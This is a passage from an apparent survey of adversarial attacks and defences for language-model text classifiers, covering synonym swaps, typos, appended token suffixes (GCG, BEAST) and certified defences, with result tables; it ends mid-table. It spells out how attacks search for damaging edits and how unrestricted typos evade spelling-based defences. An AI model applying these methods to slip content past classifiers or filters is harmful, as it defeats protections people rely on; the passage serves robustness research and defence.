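| Attack | IMDB | Short film reviews (MR) | Sentence pairs (SNLI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 42.9% → 12.7% | 20.9% → 13.2% | 53.3% → 15.6% |
| TextFooler | 85.0% → 66.0% | 91.6% → 90.6% | 97.5% → 92.2% |
| BAE (words from a language model) | 60.5% → 46.7% | 52.6% → 51.5% | 76.7% → 75.9% |

The protection carried over to other attacks on IMDB but hardly at all on the shorter texts. On Yelp business reviews, TextFooler's success rate rose slightly, from 55.9% to 57.9%. These tests were much harder than the training because TextFooler and BAE could run the model 5,000 times for each text. They also use different rules to decide which substitutions are acceptable.

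Clean accuracy changed by less than half a point on SNLI and MR, and rose from 93.97% to 94.49% on IMDB. A variant of A2T that took its replacements from a language model lowered clean accuracy on all four datasets, including by 2.4 points on SNLI. Yoo and Qi suggest that such replacements often change the meaning of a text, so the model learns from wrongly labelled examples.

### Random substitutions as a certificate

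The results so far are all accuracies under attack, which a better search could lower. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) used random substitutions to obtain a certificate for BERT. It trains the model on randomly altered texts and then, like CluCERT, labels each test text by a vote over many random copies. In each copy, it replaces every word with a random choice from a set of up to 100 related words, including the original.

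The certificate relies on overlap between these sets. If an attacker replaces "film" with "movie", SAFER will still replace "movie" with a random word, and the sets for the two words may be almost the same. The votes then can't change much. Let o be the smallest share of a word's set that it has in common with the set of any allowed synonym. Replacing any number of words can change a label's share of the votes by at most

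q = 1 − (product of o over all the words in the text)

The attacker could take q away from the correct label and add q to the runner-up. SAFER therefore certifies the text if the correct label leads by more than 2q.

Suppose ten words in a text have sets that overlap by 98%, and the sets for all the other words overlap completely. Then q = 1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 0.18, and a lead of 37 percentage points is enough. With 40 such words, q is 0.55, and even a unanimous vote would not be enough. Long reviews therefore need sets that overlap almost completely.

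Ye and colleagues achieve this by linking words through chains of synonyms. If a chain connects no more than 100 words, they all share the same set and the overlap is complete. For larger groups, each word's set contains its 100 nearest relatives. The size limit involves a trade-off, as their results for a convolutional network on IMDB show:

| Largest set | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
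| 20 words | 88.5% | 65.6% |
| 100 words | 88.1% | 81.2% |
| 1,000 words | 67.5% | 65.1% |

Small sets overlap too little, while large ones include words that change the meaning.

With BERT, SAFER certified 87.35% accuracy on IMDB, even though the attacker could replace every word that had a synonym. An ordinary BERT scored 20.1% under TextFooler. With a convolutional network on IMDB, SAFER certified 81.2% and the interval training of Jia and colleagues certified 79.7%. Most of SAFER's lead with BERT therefore comes from the stronger model, which interval training could not use. Research on certification methods that analyze a network's internals still often uses smaller models. Bouri and colleagues, for example, ran their 2026 tests on LSTMs and convolutional networks.

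SAFER's certificate is probabilistic because the method estimates the vote shares from a sample. Ye and colleagues use a statistical test that limits the chance of a false certificate, for example to 1%. The certificate covers only synonyms on the list and applies only to the voting system, which has to run BERT many times for each text.

Li and colleagues tested SAFER against an attacker using a different synonym list. On AG News, its accuracy under TextFooler was 46.6% when it had the attacker's list and 31.8% when it didn't. These tests averaged the model's scores over the random copies instead of counting votes. With voting, accuracy without the attacker's list rose to 78.6%, but they attribute much of this increase to the attack becoming less effective, because TextFooler looks for small changes in the model's scores and a single substitution often leaves the vote count unchanged. SAFER's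 certificates don't depend on any attack, so this doesn't affect them.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Only one of the newer comparisons below includes online search over word substitutions, and it tests detectors of machine-written text. Online search performed best there too under the A2T attack, but only by about one point. There is more evidence about adding noise to word vectors, most of it unfavourable.

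Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, tested FreeLB on four pretrained models. On SST2, it raised accuracy under TextFooler from 6.6% to 8.6% for BERT and from 8.6% to 10.3% for DeBERTa, a later model of the same type. It lowered accuracy from 7.8% to 6.4% for RoBERTa and from 6.6% to 6.4% for BGE-M3, a larger model built to turn texts into vectors. Training RoBERTa with FreeLB took 2.6 times as long as usual. Wang and Lin ran TextFooler with its default settings, which permit many more substitutions than Ivgi and Berant allowed. Ivgi and Berant had found that these settings could turn "compelling" into "unconvincing" in a positive review, so some of the texts counted as failures are probably mislabelled.

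Temperature scaling did far better in the same benchmark. It divides the model's scores by a fixed number, here 10, before computing the training loss. BERT's accuracy under TextFooler rose to 41.6%, and training RoBERTa this way took only 1.1 times as long as usual. But TextFooler uses changes in the model's probabilities to guide its search, and Wang and Lin note that badly calibrated probabilities can hide useful search directions from an attacker. Their benchmark has no exhaustive test or certificate to show how many failures remain.

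Random changes to the text also did better than noise in *Iron Sharpens Iron*, a 2025 paper on detectors of machine-written text. The A2T attack succeeded on 45.5% of texts against an ordinary detector and on 6% to 15% against four defences based on random changes. Against two defences that added noise to word vectors, it succeeded on 29.1% and 54.6%. The paper's own detector, trained alongside an attacker that replaces words using greedy search, had the lowest rate, 5.1%. The four random defences come from research on voting classifiers, so if they also voted in this test, the attack may have missed some of their errors.

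Tamber and colleagues found a smaller difference in the same direction for rerankers, models that reorder search results. An attacker who took replacement words from a language model needed 88 edits on average against an ordinary reranker. Training on texts with one simple edit each, such as a duplicated or swapped word, raised the average to 115, and training with noise raised it to 91.

*Small Data, Big Noise* (Cohen, Simai and Shaham, 2026) reports the most favourable recent result for noise, using DeBERTa trained on a small set of banking queries. With LoRA, which trains only a small number of added parameters, noise raised accuracy by 19.6 points, averaged over clean and randomly altered queries. With full fine-tuning, which most of the other BERT experiments used, the gain was 0.9 points. The LoRA gain was largest on clean queries, at 23.6 points, so the noise seems mainly to have helped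 the model learn the task from few examples.

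## Typos against pretrained models

The small character-level networks in the earlier experiments had a separate vector for each character, so one mistyped letter changed one vector. BERT and related models instead split text into subword tokens, so a single typo can replace one token with several others.

### How a typo changes the tokens

A tokeniser splits text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, which for BERT has about 30,000 entries. Common words usually have a token of their own, while the tokeniser builds rarer strings from shorter pieces. Suppose "beautiful" is a single token and someone types "beuatiful". The split might then be (as an illustration):

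| Text | Tokens |
|---|---|
| beautiful | beautiful |
| beuatiful | be, ua, ti, ful |

The model no longer receives the vector for "beautiful", and none of the four new vectors has to resemble it. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), which proposes building token vectors from the bytes of their spelling, describes such fragments as unrelated pieces. In its test, one typo per prompt increased the number of tokens by about 8% on average.

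HotFlip has trouble scoring typos on a token-level model. The gradient has an entry for every token at every position, so HotFlip can score replacing "beautiful" with "ugly". But "beuatiful" is split into four tokens, so HotFlip would have to add up the scores for one replacement and three insertions, and the insertions would shift every later token. Also, most swaps of one token for another don't match any single keystroke.

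*Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) overstates the difficulty when it calls gradient-based search impossible on BERT for this reason, since later attacks do use gradients over tokens to find character changes. Trial and error works better, though. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested attacks on BERT with film-review sentences, a gradient-based attack called CWBA succeeded on 73% of texts, taking about 34 seconds for each. Their own attack, Charmer, which tries character changes and measures the loss, succeeded on every text in just over a second.

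Further training can teach a language model to handle words split into unfamiliar tokens, at least when the spelling is correct. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) tested models on correctly spelled text split into single characters. Models that had only been pretrained could not continue the text coherently, but they could after being fine-tuned to follow instructions.

### Recognising the words before classifying the text

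Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, compared training on typos with using a separate network that predicts the intended words and passes them to the classifier. Their attacker could swap two adjacent characters, drop one, add one or replace one with a neighbour on the keyboard. It could not change a word's first or last character, a stop word, or any word shorter than four characters.

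BERT was fine-tuned on SST sentences to test two ways of training on typos. Random augmentation added one randomly mistyped copy of each sentence. Adversarial training added mistyped sentences that the current classifier got wrong, then repeated the process with the updated classifier until accuracy under attack stopped improving.

The word recogniser represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and a count of each letter in between, regardless of order. A bidirectional LSTM then reads the sentence and predicts each correct word from a vocabulary of 10,000. When the recogniser can't identify a word, it can pass the word on unchanged, use a second recogniser trained on a larger collection of reviews, or substitute the neutral word "a".

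The table shows BERT's accuracy when the attacker could choose among all four kinds of typo:

| Defence | No typo | One typo | Two typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Random augmentation | 90.2% | 41.0% | 15.8% |
| Adversarial training | 89.6% | 47.0% | 20.2% |
| Ordinary spell checker | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Recogniser, unknown words unchanged | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
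| Recogniser, backed by a second one | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Recogniser, neutral word | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

The attack tried every allowed version with one typo, so the one-typo accuracies are worst-case figures. For two typos, it kept the most damaging first typo and tried every allowed second typo, so it may have missed some failures.

Training on typos hardly helped, and random augmentation made BERT less robust. Pruthi and colleagues observed that the trained models had low training error but failed when the attack altered new words. The recogniser is trained directly on every word it has to restore, whereas a classifier learns about spelling only through the sentiment label.

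The most accurate recogniser was a weaker defence than a less accurate one. On heavily mistyped reviews, the version backed by a second recogniser got 6.9% of words wrong, compared with 10.6% for the version that replaces unknown words with "a". Pruthi and colleagues explain this by what they call sensitivity. They mistyped one word in every allowed way and divided the number of different inputs that reached the classifier by the number of typos tried. Lower sensitivity gives an attacker fewer chances to find a damaging input. Sensitivity was 30.3% when unknown words passed through unchanged, 14.7% with a second recogniser and 11.3% with "a".

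Sensitivity may also explain why BERT lost more accuracy than a simpler word-level LSTM. With one typo, the LSTM's accuracy fell from 79.2% to 58.6%, a drop less than half the size of BERT's. The LSTM treats most misspellings as the same unknown word, while BERT can receive a different sequence of tokens for each one.

The recogniser also worked on a second task, deciding whether two sentences are paraphrases. Two typos lowered BERT's accuracy from 89.0% to 31.0%, and the recogniser that leaves unknown words unchanged raised it to 81.5%. But this test used only 200 examples and did not include either kind of training on typos.

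### One code for a word and its typos

Jones and colleagues went further in limiting the inputs an attacker can produce. Their method, RobEn, replaces each word with a code that the word shares with most of its typos, then fine-tunes BERT on the coded text as usual. The codes don't depend on the task, so the same set works for many classifiers.

The attacker can make one typo in every word but, again, can't change a word's first or last character. Even "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 possible versions, and an SST-2 sentence has about 10^97 on average.

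RobEn starts from a list of 100,000 frequent English words and links two words if some string could be a typo of both. For example, "aut" could come from "at" by an insertion or from "aunt" by a deletion. Jones and colleagues tried two ways of turning these links into codes:

- **Connected groups:** All words joined by a chain of links share one code. A typo in a listed word then never changes its code, but the classifier can't tell the words in a group apart.
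- **Balanced clusters:** Every word starts with its own code, and the method merges codes only while the gain in stability outweighs the loss of distinctions between words. A string that could be a typo of several words gets the code of the most frequent one.

RobEn gives BERT the most frequent word of each group in place of the group's code. With balanced clusters, for 66% of SST-2 sentences, all typo versions map to a single coded text, and for the rest they usually map to only a few. Running BERT on these texts covers every version, so RobEn makes it possible to compute exhaustive accuracy even for spaces of this size.

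The table gives averages over six tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests. For the first three systems, the attack was a beam search that tried only a few typos per word:

| System | Clean | Under attack | Exhaustive |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2% | 6.6% | – |
| Random augmentation, four copies per text | 83.1% | 12.2% | – |
| Word recogniser (neutral word) | 78.2% | 35.3% | – |
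| RobEn, connected groups | 72.7% | 70.6% | 70.0% |
| RobEn, balanced clusters | 76.1% | 73.4% | 71.3% |

RobEn was at least 36 points more robust than the word recogniser, whose exhaustive accuracy could be much lower than 35.3%. RobEn lowered clean accuracy by about ten points on average, and by 15.5 points on MNLI, where the classifier judges whether one sentence implies another. On SST-2, RobEn reached an exhaustive accuracy of 80.7%, higher than even the clean accuracy of Huang and colleagues' interval-trained character network.

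Random augmentation again did little, and on two of the six tasks it lowered accuracy under attack. But the comparison doesn't include adversarial training, so these results can't show how a classifier trained against a stronger search would have done. Jones and colleagues left adversarial training out partly because Pruthi and colleagues had found little benefit from it.

### Does a spelling corrector make robust training unnecessary?

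Goyal and colleagues write that a spell checker can easily detect character-level attacks. If so, developers could correct the text first and leave the classifier unchanged. The results above partly support this, since even an ordinary spell checker did much better than training on typos.

The support depends on the attacker following rules that suit the corrector. Abad Rocamora and colleagues attacked BERT behind the word recogniser and behind RobEn, allowing up to ten character changes per sentence. They first made Charmer follow all the rules, then dropped one rule at a time. The table gives the attack's success rate on SST-2:

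| Rule dropped | Word recogniser | RobEn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.3% | 1.0% |
| Don't change the same word twice | 74.1% | 5.5% |
| Leave words under four characters alone | 74.6% | 1.0% |
| Keep each word's last character | 93.9% | 71.7% |
| Keep each word's first character | 98.6% | 88.9% |
| Use only lowercase English letters | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| All of them | 100% | 100% |

Without the rule about lowercase letters, an attacker can insert a space. "Mis erable" is still easy to read, but a system that encodes each word separately processes it as two unfamiliar words. RobEn's guarantee holds for the typos it covers, and the 1.0% is consistent with it, but someone trying to evade a filter has no reason to use only those typos. Some of the successes may be unfair, though, because an attacker with no rules can turn "not" into "now" and change the sentence's meaning.

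Adversarial training did better than the word recogniser against the unrestricted attacker. With one change allowed, the training against Charmer described earlier raised BERT's accuracy under attack from about 33% to 69%. When Charmer attacked the word recogniser without rules, it succeeded on every sentence, with an average of 1.28 changes. For the average to be that low, at least 72% of the attacks must have needed only one change. With one change allowed, accuracy with the recogniser was therefore at most about 25%, lower than with no defence.

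Three differences could explain why adversarial training worked here when it had failed for Pruthi and colleagues. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained on the version of SST with 67,349 examples, compared with at most 8,544 reviews in the earlier experiment, so their model saw typos in many more words and phrases. They also used a different training loss, and they chose the most damaging change found for each text, whereas Pruthi and colleagues chose randomly among the changes that fooled the classifier. No experiment has tested these differences separately. Adversarial training reduced clean accuracy by 5.2 points, compared with 3.9 for the recogniser and 8.5 for RobEn in the same paper.

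Correctors have trouble with ordinary human errors too. Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, put misspellings that people had really made into texts, accepted the first suggestion of Google's spell checker for each, and ran the result through Google Translate. The scores are BLEU:

| Language | Correct text | With human errors | After spell checking |
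|---|---|---|---|
| French | 43.3 | 16.7 | 21.4 |
| German | 38.7 | 18.6 | 25.0 |
| Czech | 26.5 | 12.3 | 11.2 |

Spell checking recovered less than a third of the loss in French and German, and slightly worsened performance in Czech. These results are from 2017, and newer correctors would probably do better. The word recogniser itself learned from randomly mistyped text, so using it still requires training on typos, but in a different network.

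### From one kind of typo to another

Belinkov and Bisk also asked whether training on one kind of typo helps with others. They trained translation models that build each word's vector from its characters, replacing the whole training text with a mistyped version. The human errors came from sources such as Wikipedia's edit history. The table gives BLEU scores for French:

| Training text | Correct text | Swapped letters | Scrambled words | Adjacent keys | Human errors |
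|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 42.5 | 10.5 | 1.7 | 8.3 | 17.4 |
| Swapped letters | 39.0 | 42.6 | 2.7 | 4.9 | 16.4 |
| Scrambled words | 39.5 | 39.5 | 39.7 | 3.1 | 16.6 |
| Adjacent keys | 38.5 | 10.6 | 1.1 | 38.9 | 16.9 |
| Human errors | 28.8 | 12.5 | 1.0 | 6.6 | 36.0 |
| Mixture of the last three | 37.0 | 36.9 | 36.6 | 35.3 | 31.8 |

Training on fully scrambled words helped with swapped letters, which are a mild form of scrambling, but training on swaps did not help with scrambled words. Otherwise, each model trained on one kind of typo was robust only to that kind. No single kind of artificial typo helped with human errors. Training on the mixture helped with every kind of error but lowered the score on correct text by 5.5 points.

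The high score for training on human errors may be partly due to memorisation, because the training and test texts drew their misspellings from the same list. Belinkov and Bisk examined about 40 of the German errors and found two common kinds that their artificial typos did not include. A third of the errors came from the way words sound, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem", and another third were missing letters.

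Training on a broader mixture of artificial typos helps somewhat with human errors. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) combined four kinds of artificial typo and recovered between 20% (Czech) and 50% (German) of the BLEU points lost to human errors. But the same training made no clear difference on MTNT, a collection of real social-media comments. *Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts* (Náplava, Popel and colleagues, 2021) proposed generating errors that follow the statistics of corrected texts instead of choosing their kinds and amounts arbitrarily.

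In *From Hero to Zéroe*, Eger and Benz (2020) tested RoBERTa classifiers on sentence pairs from SNLI and on toxic comments, using ten kinds of character change applied at random to 20%, 50% or 80% of the words. Spellings that sound like the original did the least damage, lowering scores by about ten points at most. Replacing letters with lookalike symbols lowered the SNLI score by more than 40 points even when only 20% of the words were changed.

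Eger and Benz then trained RoBERTa on altered texts. Accuracy improved when the training texts had the same kind of change as the test texts, but they regard this as an unrealistic upper bound, since a defender rarely knows what attack to expect. They therefore also trained on every kind of change except the one in the test. They conclude that under realistic conditions adversarial training restores RoBERTa's performance only to a limited degree.

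Robustness transfers even less between typos and word substitutions. Training against Charmer gave BERT no protection from word substitutions, so Abad Rocamora and colleagues also trained it against TextGrad, an attack that replaces tokens. The success rate of word substitutions fell from 95.2% to 71.4%, but Charmer's rose slightly, from 64.0% to 67.3%, and clean accuracy dropped to 80.9%.

Nearly all the classifier results here are for English, which may be an easy case. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) found that typos reduced performance least in English and generally more in Arabic, Hindi and Bengali. Performance also fell sharply in Russian, by 11.9% for Google's Gemma models.

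### Certificates for a limited number of edits

The edit distance between two texts, also called the Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. A certificate for distance 2 covers any two such edits anywhere in the text, including inserted spaces.

Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, obtained such certificates for character-level convolutional networks. Their method, LipsLev, uses the margin, which is the score of the predicted label minus the score of its closest rival. If one edit can change the margin by at most G, then the prediction is safe for up to

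margin / G edits, rounded down.

With a margin of 2.6 and G = 1, the certificate covers two edits. The bound G is a product of one number for each layer:

- For the character vectors, it is the largest length of any vector or the largest distance between two, whichever is greater. An insertion or deletion adds or removes one vector, and a substitution moves a vector to another's position.
- For a convolutional layer, it is the sum of the sizes of the filter's weights at each position, because one character passes through every position of the filter.
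- For the final layer, it is the size of the difference between the weights for the two labels.

Insertions and deletions cause no special difficulty here, although the stretched hull in A3T could not handle them. The network sums its filter outputs over the whole text, so shifting the later characters doesn't change their contribution.

During training, LipsLev divides each layer by its number, which keeps G at or below 1. The table shows results for networks with one convolutional layer. Each row uses the way of measuring vector length that gave LipsLev its best result for one edit:

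| Dataset | Clean | Exhaustive, one edit | Intervals, one edit | LipsLev, one edit | Charmer, two edits | LipsLev, two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 74.8% | 62.1% | 29.1% | 38.8% | 46.5% | 13.9% |
| SST-2 | 69.7% | 45.2% | 19.0% | 18.7% | 26.1% | 1.8% |
| IMDB | 74.6% | 67.4% | 61.5% | 31.4% | 59.8% | 5.9% |

LipsLev's advantage is speed. It took about a hundredth of a second per AG News item, compared with 31.5 seconds for the interval method and 29.1 seconds for trying every version at distance 1. The interval method has to run the first part of the network on all of these versions, and an item can have 85,686 of them.

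The certificates are still weak. For two edits on SST-2, LipsLev certified fewer than 2% of sentences, although 26% withstood the Charmer attack. In a separate comparison on SST-2, LipsLev also lowered clean accuracy, from 86% to 89% with ordinary training to between 63% and 67% for the same kind of network.

The exhaustive results also show how thorough Charmer is. With one edit, accuracy under Charmer was at most 0.2 points higher than under exhaustive search, so Charmer found nearly every failure on these networks. This doesn't establish that it is as thorough on BERT.

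LipsLev can't certify BERT. It would need a limit on how much one keystroke can change the tokens, and a standard transformer has no overall limit on how fast its output can change with its input.

Random deletion avoids the second problem. *CERT-ED* (2024) and *AdaptDel* (2025) certify a classifier that averages its results over many randomly altered copies of a text. In AdaptDel the alterations are deletions. If each copy loses 90% of its tokens, any token an attacker replaces will be missing from 90% of the copies, so replacing one token can change the share of copies voting for a label by at most ten percentage points. As with SAFER, the certificate holds with high probability and requires no access to the classifier's layers.

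The tokeniser still matters when the method counts edits in tokens. The typo that turned "beautiful" into "be", "ua", "ti" and "ful" counts as four edits (one substitution and three insertions). All four pieces are absent from only 0.9⁴ = 66% of the copies, so a single typo could change the vote by up to 34 percentage points instead of ten.

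## Classifiers built on large language models

A developer can turn a large language model into a classifier by fine-tuning it on labelled examples, as with BERT, or by prompting it with a description of the task and a request for a label. Most of these models are much deeper than BERT, which makes interval bounds even less practical, and the experiments on them measure accuracy under attack.

Howe, Mckenzie and colleagues (2025) ran the largest set of experiments, reported in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They fine-tuned two families of open models as classifiers: Pythia, with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5, with 0.5 to 7 billion. The tasks included detecting spam, judging the sentiment of IMDB reviews, and deciding which of two chatbot conversations was more helpful or, in a separate task, more harmless. Two artificial tasks were to decide whether two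 passwords matched and which of two words was longer. On unaltered texts, every model exceeded 85% accuracy except on the two conversation tasks, where none reached 75%.

### Ten extra tokens

In the main experiments, the attacker leaves the original text unchanged and adds ten tokens after it. In one example, the text added to an ordinary work email begins "honesty debtors rheumatoid stick wretched". Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so there are about 10^47 possible additions, too many to enumerate.

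The simpler of the two main attacks, RandomToken, fills all ten places with random tokens and checks whether the classifier gives a wrong answer. If it doesn't, the attack draws ten new tokens, up to 1,280 times in the tests on ordinarily trained models.

The other attack is greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG, which builds on HotFlip's gradient estimate. Each iteration changes one of the ten tokens:

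1. Run the classifier forward and backward, and use the gradient to estimate the effect of every possible token at each position.
2. Shortlist the 256 most promising tokens for each position, which gives 2,560 possible replacements.
3. Draw 128 of these replacements at random.
4. Run the classifier on all 128 resulting texts and keep the one with the highest loss.

HotFlip makes the replacement with the highest estimated damage, which is why it chose "xin" over the more damaging "nin" in the earlier example. GCG would choose "nin" if it tested both, so the gradient only has to put a damaging token among the candidates it tests.

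GCG can still miss good replacements. It tests only 5% of its shortlist in each iteration and keeps only one text, so an early choice can prevent it from finding better texts later. It also needs far more computation than HotFlip. An attack with 64 iterations tests 8,192 candidate texts, although the model can reuse its calculations for the text before the added tokens.

### A growing pool and a longer search

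Adversarial training starts from the fine-tuned classifier and an empty pool of attacked texts. Each round has three steps:

1. Attack 200 training texts using the current classifier, and add the results to the pool.
2. Assemble 1,000 training examples from the pool and the unaltered texts.
3. Train the classifier on these examples with their original labels.

The table shows how the mixture changes for a model with one billion parameters, which trains for eight rounds. The last column follows from the formula that Howe and colleagues give for the length of the attack:

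| Round | Texts in the pool | Attacked texts used | Unaltered texts used | GCG iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 800 | 15 |
| 2 | 400 | 400 | 600 | 22 |
| 3 | 600 | 600 | 400 | 29 |
| 4 | 800 | 800 | 200 | 36 |
| 8 | 1,600 | 800 | 200 | 64 |

From the fifth round, the pool holds more texts than a round can use. The procedure ranks them by loss and by how recently they joined the pool, then averages the two ranks. It favours texts with high average ranks, halving a text's weight for every 139 places it falls. The method falls between offline and online augmentation, since each round attacks the current classifier but also reuses texts that fooled earlier versions.

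The schedule is a curriculum in that the share of attacked texts rises from 20% to 80% and the search becomes more thorough. The budget stays at ten tokens, so the perturbation space doesn't grow.

Interval training needs its curriculum at the start, whereas here the curriculum is needed later, because an attack of fixed strength hardly ever succeeds once the classifier has become robust to it. The attack must therefore grow stronger to keep producing useful texts. Howe and colleagues don't compare the final robustness of classifiers trained with rising and fixed attack strengths, so the benefit of the curriculum is unknown.

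### The effects of size and computation

Without adversarial training, larger models were not consistently more robust. Larger Pythia models needed more GCG iterations to reach a given attack success rate, but Qwen2.5 models of different sizes needed similar numbers.

Adversarial training had a much clearer effect. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of all sizes. Accuracy on unaltered texts usually stayed the same or improved.

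Even a small amount of adversarial training helped. On the spam task, an attack using a millionth of the pretraining computation succeeded 50% of the time against ordinary Pythia classifiers. After adversarial training that used 0.001% of the pretraining computation, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time. Pythia was pretrained on 300 billion tokens, so the adversarial training used about as much computation as pretraining on three million more.

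Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation in total. Running the largest Pythia model on a token takes about 1,500 times as much computation as running the smallest, which far outweighs the reduction in rounds.

An earlier workshop version, *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness* (2024), reported that larger models respond "substantially more effectively" to adversarial training. The 2025 paper instead finds that large and small models benefit proportionally, so a large model that starts out more robust remains so, but its advantage doesn't grow.

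Attackers also gain from more computation. Let ρ be the attack success rate and κ the computation spent on the attack. Howe and colleagues fit the relationship

log₁₀(ρ / (1 − ρ)) = a · log₁₀ κ + b

where a and b depend on the model, the task and the attack. The odds of success, ρ / (1 − ρ), therefore grow in proportion to κ to the power a. If a were 0.5, four times as much computation would double the odds and raise a 5% success rate to about 9.5%. Attack success also rose smoothly with computation against adversarially trained models, so a rate below 5% applies only to an attack of that strength.

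For a model of fixed size, doubling the computation used for adversarial training meant that the attacker needed more computation to keep a 2% success rate, but less than twice as much. Larger models shifted this balance towards the defender, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defence could eventually require less computation than attack if the trend continues. Their calculation compares the computation for all of training with that for attacking one text, although the defender trains only once and an attacker who needs a new ending for each text must repeat the attack every time.

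### From one attack to another

Howe and colleagues also tested the trained classifiers against attacks not used in training. One of these attacks, BEAST, takes 25 tokens from a small language model and chooses among them with beam search, without using gradients.

| Attack in training | Attack in testing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, up to 64 iterations | GCG, 128 iterations | Models of all sizes became more robust |
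| GCG | BEAST | Models of all sizes became more robust |
| RandomToken | GCG | Success fell from above 95% to below 75% for small models, and less for large ones |
| GCG, tokens at the end | GCG, tokens 90% of the way through | Large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving |
| GCG, tokens at the end | GCG, tokens at the start | No size was reliably robust |

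The RandomToken result fits the earlier experiments, in which random changes gave little protection against a gradient-guided search. Unlike plain random augmentation, RandomToken keeps drawing new endings until one fools the classifier or it reaches the draw limit. Even with up to 2,048 draws per text, it prepared the models poorly for GCG.

The last two rows suggest that the classifiers had partly learned where to expect the added tokens. Howe and colleagues suspect that small models learn simple ways to recognise an unexpected ending, which would explain why even random endings helped them. The test with tokens at the start ran only once because adding tokens there prevents the model from reusing most of its calculations.

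### Why these results don't cover synonyms or typos

GCG could replace words within a text, but here it only adds tokens. Every original word remains, so a classifier can defeat the attack by learning to ignore the added tokens. A synonym swap or a typo alters an original word, and a classifier that ignores that word may lose the one that decides the label. The fall in attack success to below 5% is therefore weak evidence of how well these classifiers would handle altered words.

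Training against word and token substitutions doesn't reliably protect against inserted sentences either. Tamber and colleagues found that it left models that score texts vulnerable to these insertions. Combining several kinds of adversarial training could protect a model better than training only against the attack used in the test.

Added tokens can also change the correct label, though probably less often than a poor synonym does. Most of the published endings are meaningless, but one BEAST attack added "They say you're too moronic" after two conversations, when the classifier had to choose the more harmless one. A reader could reasonably take the insult as part of the second conversation.

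Defending a classifier by rejecting texts that contain improbable strings is difficult. Howe and colleagues used a language model to measure how improbable the passages in 21 texts were before and after BEAST attacked them. The most improbable passage became more improbable in only two texts, because the originals already contained more improbable passages elsewhere. A filter strict enough to catch the attacks would therefore also reject many ordinary texts.

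### Synonym swaps against larger classifiers

Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, tested synonym substitutions on classifiers that detect hate speech, political bias and gender bias. They fine-tuned each model on 600 texts and attacked it with TextFooler and A2T. The table averages their results over both attacks and all three tasks:

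| Model | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Attack accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 110 million | 74.4% | 39.8% | 46.5% |
| BERT-large | 340 million | 71.9% | 36.7% | 49.2% |
| RoBERTa | 125 million | 76.1% | 44.2% | 41.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | 78.0% | 46.2% | 40.6% |
| GPT-2 | 117 million | 73.7% | 41.5% | 43.9% |
| GPT-2-large | 762 million | 76.2% | 42.5% | 44.2% |
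| GPT-2-xl | 1.5 billion | 78.0% | 39.7% | 49.5% |
| Gemma | 2 billion | 75.2% | 33.3% | 55.9% |
| Phi-2 | 2.7 billion | 79.4% | 40.0% | 50.0% |

The three largest models had the highest attack success rates. They were also the only ones trained with LoRA, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of the training method. Turbal and colleagues write that attacks succeeded less often against larger BERT models, but their figures show the opposite on all three tasks.

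Training first on 12,000 texts from a related task usually made the classifiers more vulnerable, raising the attack success rate in 25 of the 30 combinations of model and task. For BERT on gender bias, the rate rose from 43.6% to 55.8% while clean accuracy improved by one point, so choosing by clean accuracy alone would have favored the less robust classifier.

Adversarial training helped only slightly. Turbal and colleagues trained BERT on the three tasks in turn, with attacked texts making up 10% of the training data, then tested it on all three. Average accuracy under the A2T attack rose from 49.2% to 50.6%. They describe the improvement as strongest on hate speech, the first task, but accuracy under attack on that task was lower with adversarial training (52.5%) than without it (55.0%). They used far fewer attacked texts than Howe and colleagues did, and they did not adversarially train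 the larger models.

Prompted models are also vulnerable to synonym swaps. *Confidence Elicitation* (2025) attacked LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct by prompting the model to state its confidence in its answer, then using that to guide the search for synonym swaps. This gives an attacker some of the information that the model's probabilities would provide, without access to its parameters. The attack succeeded more often when the attacker could change more words or choose from more synonyms per word.

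*JevAdvBench* (2026) reports that synonym substitutions and older search-based attacks barely affect Jev, a model trained with reinforcement learning to make calibrated decisions. However, *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) found that synonym substitutions significantly lowered the scores of nearly all the language models it tested, and that larger models were not consistently more robust. It covered broader tasks than classification, such as answering questions. Jev's resistance may therefore come from its training or its task, and is not yet evidence that new models in general resist these attacks.

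### Typos with and without adversarial training

Cohen and colleagues directly tested adversarial training against typos, though on DeBERTa rather than a larger model. The classifier, which used LoRA and 1,000 unaltered training examples, had to identify how two words were related in meaning.

Their method lists every version of a text with one character changed, converts each into token vectors, and uses the gradient to estimate which version raises the loss most. Part of each training batch uses the chosen typos, and the rest uses noise on the token vectors. The table gives accuracy on unaltered texts and on texts with three kinds of typo:

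| Training | No typo | Deleted character | Swapped characters | Doubled character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.8% | 60.7% | 56.8% | 68.5% |
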